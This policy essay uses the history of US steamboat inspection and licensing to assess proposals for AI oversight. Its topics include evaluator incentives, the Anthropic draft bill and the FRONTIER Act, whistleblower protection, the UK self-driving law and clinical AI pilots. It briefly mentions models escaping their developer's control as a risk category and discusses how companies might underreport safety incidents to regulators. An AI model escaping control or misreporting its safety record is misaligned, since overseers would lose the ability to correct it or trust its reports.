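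### Who controlled the licenses

In 1853, soon after Congress introduced licensing, an engineers' association in Cincinnati tried to gain control of it by asking the Board to have inspectors grant or refuse licenses based on examinations held by the engineers' own societies. The Board refused, saying that engineers could present any evidence about an applicant, but that inspectors had to judge it and "cannot transfer this power to others".

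Pilots had more success, if Mark Twain is right. Twain had been a licensed Mississippi pilot, and Mashaw cites his account of the Pilots' Benevolent Association in *Life on the Mississippi* (1883). According to Twain, an applicant for a license needed the signatures of two licensed pilots. Once every licensed pilot belonged to the association, nobody outside it could sign, and "the making of pilots was at an end".

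The 1852 Act required inspectors to inquire diligently into a pilot's skill and character, but it did not require those signatures. The signature requirement probably came from a local rule or custom, or from Twain's memory. Still, asking experienced pilots about an applicant was a natural way to make the inquiry, and doing so could have given the association control without any inspector intending it. The 1871 rule on accepting learners fits Twain's story.

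Engineers complained of the opposite problem. The Marine Engineers' Beneficial Association, a union that grew out of a Buffalo engineers' association founded in 1854, says that it fought the summary revocation of licenses for union activity and for protests over safety. A post on a mariners' forum, *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852*, repeats this from the union's history without naming a case, so it is weak evidence of how often it happened. The claim is plausible, though, because the law let inspectors judge an engineer's character and habits, and an inspector who disliked unions could have used those criteria against union members or protesters. An engineer who lost his license would have been worse off than one who lost only his job, because no other boat could hire him as an engineer.

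### From nine heads to one

The nine supervising inspectors each ran a district, but nobody was in charge of the service as a whole. William Gouge, the Treasury agent who attended the Board's meetings, complained in 1855 that it was "a body with nine heads". The Board's president did little more than chair its annual debates, and the Secretary of the Treasury had few powers over the Board. In 1860 the Secretary passed on complaints about lax and uneven enforcement and asked the Board to redraw its districts. The Board declined, saying its own earlier investigation had shown the complaints to be unfounded.

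In 1871 Congress put a Supervising Inspector-General in charge, under the direction of the Secretary of the Treasury. The President appointed him with the Senate's consent, and his salary was $3,500 a year. The Board kept its power to make rules, which now had the full force of law once the Secretary approved them. Local inspectors who lacked the qualifications required by the new Act lost their posts. Congress also barred states from requiring steamboat pilots to hold a state license as well as the federal one.

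The Act gave inspectors a new way to catch violations between visits. The U.S. Congress required steam registers that would record each time the pressure exceeded the permitted limit and the highest pressure reached. Inspectors had to secure the registers so that nobody aboard could tamper with them. If the register worked and the inspector read it, an engineer who kept the pressure down during an inspection could no longer be sure of hiding a later violation.

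Politics still influenced appointments after the service came under a single head. In 1880 the Supervising Inspector-General complained that the judges and customs collectors who helped choose local inspectors often cared more about getting a favorite appointed than about the service. He wanted supervising inspectors to make the nominations alone, so that somebody would be responsible for bad ones. In 1896 the President placed local inspectors under civil service rules, which required examinations. Two years later the Supervising Inspector-General called this a failure, because it caused delays and too few candidates would take the examination.

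### The *General Slocum*

On June 15, 1904, the excursion steamer *General Slocum* caught fire on New York's East River with more than 1,300 people aboard, mostly women and children on a church outing. About a thousand of them died. Federal inspectors had certified the boat less than six weeks earlier. The life preservers were 13 years old, and many fell apart in passengers' hands because the cork inside had crumbled. The fire hose burst. The crew had not practiced fire drills and launched none of the lifeboats.

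In 1906 a federal jury convicted the captain, William Van Schaick, of failing to hold fire drills and maintain the fire equipment, but could not agree on manslaughter. He was sentenced to ten years and paroled after about three and a half. President Taft pardoned him in 1912. Prosecutors also tried Henry Lundberg, the inspector who had passed the life preservers, but never won a conviction. Nobody from the company that owned the boat went to prison.

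Lundberg received a government salary and the owner had not chosen him, so he lacked the incentives that had ruined inspection under the 1838 Act. But testing hundreds of life preservers was tedious, and he could sign the certificate without testing them properly. Changing who pays inspectors removes a reason to cheat, but somebody else still has to re-examine some of the boats they pass to give them a reason to work hard.

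Reports from the Great Lakes published by the Department of Commerce and Labor (1906) suggest that inspectors became stricter after the fire. Inspectors in Chicago and Milwaukee listed no licenses suspended or revoked over safety equipment from January 1904 until the fire, but at least eight between August and November. Several of these followed inspections made between the annual ones. On the *Puritan*, inspectors found rotten life preservers and suspended the captain's license for 90 days. On the *Illinois*, where the log recorded regular boat drills, they found the lifeboats stuck fast with paint and revoked the captain's license. Some of the increase may be seasonal, since many lake passenger boats did not run in winter.

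The inspectors could punish a captain without getting the boat repaired. In October the Milwaukee inspectors suspended Thomas Barry's license over missing equipment on the *City of Fremont*. In mid-November the Chicago inspectors found the same boat filthy and carrying life preservers marked with the names of other steamers, and they revoked his license. A captain could hold drills and refuse to sail, but he may have had little say over whether the owner bought new equipment.

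Officials treated owners much more leniently than captains. In the Marquette district, inspectors reported four steamers that year for running on expired certificates. The 1871 Act set a $500 fine for running a steamer in breach of its rules, but officials reduced one owner's fine to $50 and another's to $25, and the other two paid nothing. Some of these violations may have been trivial.

The Chicago, Milwaukee and Marquette reports mention five appeals over licenses in 1904, and the supervising inspector upheld the local board every time. These rulings do not show that appeals were a real check on the boards, because he was reviewing the work of officials he supervised. The boards may still have been right in all five cases.

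### Who pays, chooses and disciplines AI evaluators

AI evaluators often depend on the companies they examine. The British and American government institutes have public funding but rely largely on developers' consent to test their systems. In the EU, a developer usually chooses and pays the notified body that assesses its system, although a national authority can withdraw that body's approval. Private evaluators also need developers to give them access, and a developer that dislikes their findings may not invite them back.

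In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess the largest developers' models and practices for catastrophic risks. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report an imminent risk to it within 72 hours (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

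That condition would not have solved the problem of 1838, when the fee was a flat five dollars but inspectors still competed for the next boat. An evaluator paid by a developer would likewise compete for the next model. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report raises the chance that the developer switches to a rival by 25 percentage points. The report would cost the evaluator an average of $500,000 in income the next year, even though its fee for the report was fixed.

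There is good modern evidence that changing these arrangements works. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Measuring pollution is also easier than judging an AI model, but auditors hired by factories have much the same incentives as evaluators hired by AI developers.

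A government could do something similar for AI by charging developers a fee, putting the money in a common fund and choosing the evaluators itself. Random assignment might be difficult if only a few organizations have the skills. Even then, a second evaluator could repeat some of the tests, which would help guard against both a biased evaluator and one who, like Lundberg, did not look closely enough.

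### Two proposals in Congress

The main AI safety bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's five original cosponsors include the Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would require independent audits, reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers. OpenAI has endorsed it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

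The two proposals differ most clearly on who can be an evaluator. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim points out that Anthropic's draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, has no standards or licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Burke heard much the same about inspectors in 1848. Licensing evaluators would let the government revoke their licenses, but it would help only if the government was willing to do so.

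Critics also say the draft would make a dangerous model harder to block. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators. According to Hashim, the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft omits the harm from leaving the model in use.

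Under the law Congress passed in 1852, a steamboat inspector who found a cracked boiler refused the certificate, and the boat stayed at the dock while the owner appealed. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay in use while the government made its case. This is a serious weakness if the danger is as urgent as the draft requires.

There is a reasonable argument for involving a court, however. An official who can stop a model on his own authority can also do it to punish a company he dislikes, and Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's fear of a capricious executive branch. The marine engineers' complaints about revoked licenses suggest that this fear has some basis. A law could keep the speed of the steamboat inspectors and still guard against abuse by letting the department stop a model for a few days, with written reasons, and then requiring it to convince a judge.

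Both proposals would override state laws on the most advanced AI, such as California's. Anthropic's draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida tried in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The draft might prevent such an attempt. Congress overrode state licenses for steamboat pilots too, but it already had a federal license to replace them and a Board that could update the rules. Hashim objects that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, but he prefers its provisions on company security, models escaping containment and the automation of AI research to the FRONTIER Act's.

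Neither proposal had become law by the end of October 2026. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills that month, and on September 29 AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. After the leak, Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to start again.

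### Safety staff without a license

The people best placed to warn an evaluator usually work for the developer. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

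The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a genuine rule about confidential information while telling METR something it needed to know. A company has good reasons to protect secrets that could help thieves or competitors. But if the company alone decides what its staff can tell an evaluator, the evaluator may learn only what the company wants it to know. Outsiders cannot judge who was right without knowing what the three told METR and what OpenAI's policies allowed.

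A steamboat engineer was in a stronger position in one respect because he had a legal duty to report defects, so his employer could not claim that he had no business talking to the inspectors. A dismissed engineer kept his license unless the inspectors found a reason to take it away, and he could look for work on another boat. A similar license would not have saved the three OpenAI researchers' jobs, but officials could have held a hearing on whether they had acted properly and published the reasons for the decision.

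A license might also have made things worse for them. OpenAI could have complained to the licensing board, and if the board had sided with the company, it could have barred all three from the whole industry. Much would depend on who sat on the board. A board drawn from the largest developers would have the same weakness as a pilots' association that decided who could become a pilot.

### What whistleblower law adds

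Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing or danger, without requiring them to hold a license. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at the most advanced developers. Their employer cannot punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally.

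If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This shifts the burden of proof much as the 1838 rule on boiler explosions did.

The protection has gaps. METR is a private organization, so a message to it would not in itself count as a report to the authorities. The danger also has to be catastrophic, which the Act defines using the same thresholds as Anthropic's draft, 50 people or $1 billion. A researcher who reported that a model was giving patients the wrong dose might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. If a federal law overrode the whole California Act, the Act's protection would disappear unless Congress replaced it.

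The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law to protect AI workers who report security vulnerabilities or violations.

These laws allow people to report problems, whereas the steamboat laws required engineers to. A duty to report can help an employee who wants to report a fault but doesn't want to look disloyal, because she can say she had no choice. It can also frighten people into reporting trivial problems. California's AI law offers no reward for reporting, while the steamboat laws paid informers half of certain fines. But $250 would not have replaced an engineer's wages for long if no captain would hire him again.

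American shipping law still requires licensed officers to point out defects to the government's inspectors, but it now gives them some protection. An official who reveals the name of an officer who reported a defect faces discipline if the disclosure was unauthorized. Congress could give AI safety staff the same duty and protection, and treat a report to a licensed evaluator as a report to the government. It would first have to license the evaluators, so that a developer could trust them with its secrets and an employee could be sure she was reporting to the right people.

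## What changes when software does the operator's work

In a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, Lindsey uses the Steamboat Acts to criticize S.B. 1047, a California bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Lindsey concludes that rules should be specific, that a central expert agency should enforce them, and that governments should control a machine's use as well as its design.

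The steamboat evidence only partly supports specific rules. Explosions became much rarer after the detailed law of 1852, but Congress changed so much else at once that the detail may not be the reason. Some specific rules did harm or went out of date, such as the iron rudder chains and the 110-pound boiler standard. S.B. 1047 had a similar weakness. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. Lindsey cites a projection that the price of this much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the bill would have stopped covering models of the same size as they became cheaper to build. Lindsey also wants officials to review rules regularly, which the record supports more clearly than it supports detailed rules.

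The case for a central agency rests mostly on complaints about uneven enforcement. The big fall in explosions came in the 1850s, while nine supervising inspectors ran their own districts. The best figures stop in 1860, eleven years before Congress put one official in charge. Lindsey blames the *Sultana* disaster partly on fragmented enforcement. Fragmentation may explain the overloading, but a head office in Washington would not have examined the patch on the boat's boiler unless it also had a rule that repairs suspended the certificate.

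Lindsey's argument is strongest on use. Captain Perrin's orders on the *Moselle* and the overloading of the *Sultana* were both failures of use. However, Lindsey treats passenger limits as an advance made by the 1871 law, when the *Sultana*'s certificate had already set one in 1865. A limit on use needs someone present with the authority and a reason to enforce it. Congress could give part of that job to the engineer because every set of boilers had one standing beside it, but many AI systems have nobody in that position.

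### Copies, updates and downloads

Each steamboat had its own boilers, and most flaws in one boiler were not shared by others. Suppose 1,000 boats have separately made boilers, each with a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. About ten boats will have one, and inspectors can learn from the first explosion in time to check the rest. Now suppose 1,000 hospitals use copies of one model, which has a 1 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. There is a 99 percent chance that no hospital has the flaw and a 1 percent chance that they all do. The average is ten in both cases, but a government, an insurer or a hospital system would find it much harder to cope with 1,000 failures at once.

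Human overseers could help here, because 1,000 nurses are unlikely to all make the same mistake at the same time. They would help less if their training had taught them all to trust the same kind of output. Copying also widens the effect of each enforcement decision. An inspector who refused a certificate kept one boat at the dock, whereas an official who suspends a model stops it in every hospital. That does a lot of good if the flaw is real, but a lot of harm if the official is wrong.

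A certificate also depends on the machine staying roughly as the inspector found it. The *Sultana*'s patch was an emergency repair, but AI developers change their models routinely, and a hospital can change a system's behavior just by rewriting its standing instructions. If an inspector certifies a system in January and the developer updates it every month, by the end of February the certificate describes a version the hospital no longer uses. The overseer's knowledge goes out of date too, so her license might have to cover only the versions she has trained on, as a steamboat pilot's license covered only certain waters.

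With a downloadable model, it may be impossible to know in advance who the operator will be. Anyone with the weights can run, supervise and retrain the model, and so be its deployer, overseer and developer at once. In 1852 an inspector could board a boat and ask to see the engineer's license, but no official can check every private computer. A government could still require licensed oversight when somebody uses such a model to treat patients or approve loans, since hospitals and banks are easy to find. Criminals would not apply for a license, so their use can be controlled only through the decision about whether the developer should publish the weights.

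### Too many users and too much code

More than a billion people use AI, too many to license. The two Louisville inspectors licensed 439 people in their first three months, and at that pace, examining a billion people in a year would take about 570,000 pairs of inspectors. It would also be wasteful, because most users are asking for help with things like a letter or a recipe. The provisional comparison of AI users to steamboat pilots therefore fits poorly. Most users are more like passengers, though they can give the machine orders. A license makes sense only for the much smaller number whose use of AI could seriously hurt someone else.

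Licensing the engineers who build AI would cover less of the work each year, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. A developer could have a licensed engineer approve everything the AI writes. But suppose she used to write 20 changes a week and now has to approve 200. If it takes half an hour to check one properly, she needs 100 hours a week. She will end up approving changes she has barely read, much as an inspector passed the *General Slocum*'s rotten life preservers.

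A government could limit how many changes one person may approve, which would slow the developer to the speed of its reviewers. Or it could certify the coding system and the automated tests that the system's work has to pass. Certification would probably be more practical, but it moves the safeguard from the person to the machine, and the developer would then need a way to find faults that both the coding system and the tests had missed.

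### Aircraft and nuclear plants

Aviation and nuclear power have long used both controls. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each aircraft design and each aircraft, and licenses pilots and mechanics. An airline captain needs a rating for the particular type of aircraft and must keep passing checks, often in a simulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power plants and the people at their controls. An operator's license covers a particular plant and lasts six years, with regular retesting during that time.

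These systems can fail at the point where operator and machine interact. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from a reactor, while an indicator light led the licensed operators to think it had closed. They cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. A steamboat engineer would have recognized this as a low-water accident. Regulators responded by tightening requirements for both operator training and control room design.

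Boeing's 737 MAX is closer to the problem with AI, because software had taken over part of the pilot's work. A program called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and persuaded the FAA that pilots did not need simulator training on the new model. Faulty readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS on one flight in 2018 and another in 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The aircraft was certified and the pilots were licensed, but the pilots on the first flight did not know that MCAS existed. The FAA let the MAX fly again only after Boeing changed the software, and it also required simulator training for pilots.

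When a manufacturer moves a task from the operator to the software, the regulator has to reconsider what the operator needs to know. A government that licensed AI overseers through one agency and certified AI systems through another could easily miss the need to do this. Aviation and nuclear power still put a trained person at the controls, but Britain has written a law for vehicles that may have nobody in them.

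### Britain's law on self-driving vehicles

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and its software had failed to recognize her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a video on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had neglected her job, but people are bad at watching a machine for hours when it rarely makes mistakes. A law that puts all the responsibility on the operator gives the company less reason to fix the software.

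Parliament took a different approach in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which divides up what a driver used to do. A vehicle must first satisfy a self-driving test, which requires that it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road ready to intervene. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The government judges this for particular places and conditions, so a car might pass for motorways in dry weather and fail for city streets. The authorization must list those places and conditions, much as a boiler's certificate states a pressure limit.

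| Job | Who has it under the 2024 Act | Nearest steamboat equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| How the vehicle drives itself | A company named on a public register | None; the crew ran the boat |
| Watching for trouble when nobody in the vehicle is in charge | A licensed operator, usually a company | Engineer and owner |
| Taking over when the vehicle asks | The person in the driving seat, if the vehicle needs one | Engineer |

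Every authorized vehicle must have a company responsible for keeping it up to the standard of the self-driving test. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. If the vehicle breaks a traffic law, the government can suspend the authorization, even on suspicion alone while it investigates. The company can appeal. These powers are much closer to those of the steamboat inspectors than to those in Anthropic's draft bill, under which officials would have to go to court first.

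Some vehicles will still need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), she must be fit to drive, awake and in the driving seat, but she does not have to watch the road. She is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. She remains responsible for things such as insurance and children's seat belts, and she becomes responsible for the driving again once the car has signaled her to take over and given her time to do so. An existing international rule for automated lane-keeping gives her at least ten seconds. At 70 miles an hour the car covers more than 300 meters in that time, so the Act also requires it to keep driving safely while she gets ready and to handle the situation if she never responds.

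If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Department for Transport compares this role, in some respects, to running a bus company, because the operator has to know where the vehicles are, maintain them and deal with problems. Some operators will have staff in a control room who advise the software when it can't handle a situation. The department's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) asks the public what training and health checks these assistants should have, what hours they should work and how many vehicles each should be allowed to support at once. Congress could have asked all but the last of these questions about steamboat engineers in 1852. An engineer watched one set of boilers, but an assistant supporting 30 cars might have three that need help in the same minute.

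The Act also gives individuals a reason to be honest. A company that misleads the government about safety, or withholds information it has to provide, commits a crime. The government can require the company to nominate a person responsible for the information, and that person also commits the crime unless she took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or fourteen if the missing information would have revealed a danger that then killed or badly injured someone. Independent inspectors will investigate accidents to find the cause without assigning blame. The steamboat inspectors had to do both, which gave engineers who feared blame a reason to keep quiet.

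### A driving test for software

The Act requires the government to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". To apply that standard, the Department for Transport's draft *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, proposes judging vehicles by their behavior, including how they respond to hazards, obey traffic rules and treat other road users. The agency that tests human drivers has helped adapt its examiners' framework for software, so the certification of vehicles draws on the test used to license people.

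Officials have to look at how a vehicle drives because waiting for death statistics would take too long. Britain has roughly one road death for every 200 million vehicle miles. By the rule given earlier for tests that find no failures, a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95 percent sure that it was no deadlier than ordinary traffic. Fifteen cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 800 years to cover that distance.

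But a human driving test works partly because people resemble each other. The examiner does not have to check whether someone who handles a roundabout well can also recognize a child in a dinosaur costume, because presumably they can. Software that handles the roundabout might not recognize the child. For software, the driving test therefore has to be a first step, with regulators relying more on crash records as the miles add up. The department cites Waymo's research on its driverless cars in American cities, which found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. That is strong evidence for Waymo's cars on those roads. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee doubts that such results will necessarily carry over to London's more complicated streets. This is a fair point, and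 the Act allows for it by tying each authorization to particular places.

Most of the system has not started, so nobody knows yet whether it works. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) dates the remaining parts of the Act to late 2027. Until then, companies can apply to run pilots without a safety driver. Officials assess the vehicle and the operator separately, and the company must report safety incidents within 24 hours of learning about them. Permits for driverless passenger services became available on May 15, 2026.

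London's first robotaxi service began on September 3, when Uber and the British company Wayve started carrying paying passengers with a licensed driver in every car. Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*, reports that the city's transport authority approved up to 15 vehicles for a year. According to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, the driver remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. For now, London has the arrangement that failed in Tempe, except that the city has licensed the drivers to carry passengers.

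In its 2025 consultation, the department also asked when a change to a vehicle's software should require a new authorization, but it did not propose an answer. A rule would need to let companies repair known faults quickly without letting them replace the driving software that officials had tested with software they had not.

Much of this could work for AI systems with a specific job. A government could authorize software to draft certain kinds of hospital letters, make its developer responsible for the drafting, and license the hospital to oversee it. This would be harder for a general-purpose model, which has no equivalent of a list of approved roads. It would not work for a downloaded model unless a company agreed to take responsibility for it.

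### Licensing software as a practitioner

New doctors treat patients under supervision before they practice alone. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, ask whether clinical AI should go through a similar process. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks such as reading one kind of scan. A language model that can discuss any symptom does not fit that system well.

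CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* describes the proposal, under which a developer would get a license for its base model, with a defined scope of practice and minimum scores. The license would need renewing, and digital boards would hear complaints and could put a system on probation, require changes to it or revoke its license. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that liability would shift as the system gained independence. The supervising doctor and the hospital would be liable for high-risk work, and the developer for low-risk work that the system did on its own.

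A license for an AI model is mostly a certificate with renewal and discipline attached, because the thing being examined is a machine. Only some of the ways that licensing made steamboats safer would carry over. Screening would, if the examination was good. The threat of revocation would work differently, because a model has no livelihood to lose, although its developer could lose business. A steamboat engineer could also refuse a dangerous order and cite his license as the reason. Software can refuse orders only if its developer has trained it to, and the developer can instead train it to comply.

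*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), an editorial on the proposal, calls it a "clever thought experiment" but raises the difficulties of deciding who is responsible and finding regulators with enough expertise. Deciding who is responsible is harder. If a hospital's instructions cause a model to overlook a drug allergy after an update, a sliding scale of liability does not settle whether the hospital or the developer should pay.

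Some American legislators want to keep a licensed person in charge instead. *Governing AI in Mental Health*, a review of state legislation, describes bills in Oklahoma, Texas, Rhode Island and Massachusetts that would require professionals to supervise or continuously monitor mental-health AI, and others in Illinois, Louisiana and Nevada that would require clinicians to verify its output. These bills resemble the 1852 law more closely than Bressman and colleagues' plan does, but they depend on clinicians having time to check the AI's work.

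### Utah's trial

Utah has come closest to trying the idea. In January 2026 it let the company Doctronic use an AI system to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The system cannot start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Rather than license the system, the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company kept to a contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

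Supervision loosens in steps. According to Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, a doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review the decisions afterwards. Medical Economics (2026) instead reports that doctors must review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug, which would be a much stricter rule.

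In the first five months of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of its recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So out of every 100 requests, the system would have renewed six or seven that a doctor would not. Doctors also disagree with each other, and the published result does not show how often a second doctor would have sided with the software. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review.

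The stages include too few patients to reveal rare harms. If one renewal in 2,000 would seriously injure a patient, the first 250 cases have only about a 12 percent chance of including one, and all 1,250 have a 47 percent chance. The software may also change between stages. Doctronic might never finish if it had to start again after every major update, but without restarting, the software that worked alone could be different from the software that doctors had supervised. One solution would be to run each new version on the old cases and send doctors only those where its decision had changed.

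In April the state's medical licensing board demanded that Utah shut the trial down immediately, because it thought automated renewals skipped important clinical checks. The state's AI office pointed out that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, and the trial went on. The board's members know about prescribing, but they also have an interest in who is allowed to do it, like the Cincinnati engineers who wanted to examine their own competitors. The AI office has the opposite interest, since it approved the trial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) shows that in May the office was still considering whether to require that the system have access to each patient's existing health records. It would have been better to decide that before the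 first patient took part.

### Results that would show these systems work

A better trial in Utah would randomly assign patients who ask for a prescription renewal to the AI system or to an ordinary clinic. Researchers would count unsafe renewals, missed doses and hospital visits over the following months. Missed doses matter because a clinic that is slow to renew prescriptions can also hurt people. If ordinary clinics made a serious mistake in 1 percent of renewals, the trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an error rate twice as high for the AI system.

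The trial should also measure what happens when doctors stop checking renewals in advance. Suppose serious mistakes reach 1 patient in 1,000 when doctors check first, and 10 in 1,000 when they only check afterwards. The advance checks were then preventing most of the serious mistakes, and the system is not ready to work alone. If the rate barely changes, the state has good reason to move to the next stage.

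In Britain, the most useful comparison would be between driverless cars and human drivers on the same streets at the same hours. To learn whether licensing the operator adds anything to authorizing the vehicle, officials could vary the number of cars each remote assistant supports and measure how long passengers in trouble wait for help. If an assistant with 30 cars responds as quickly as one with five, the software is handling nearly everything, and strict rules for assistants would probably add little. If waits get much longer, the assistants are doing work comparable to a steamboat engineer's and need a similar license.

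Both governments should also check the companies' reports against police and hospital records. A company that reports ten collisions when police records show eleven is probably being honest. If police records show forty, the regulator is judging the software on false evidence and should suspend the company's permission to operate until it finds out why the counts differ.
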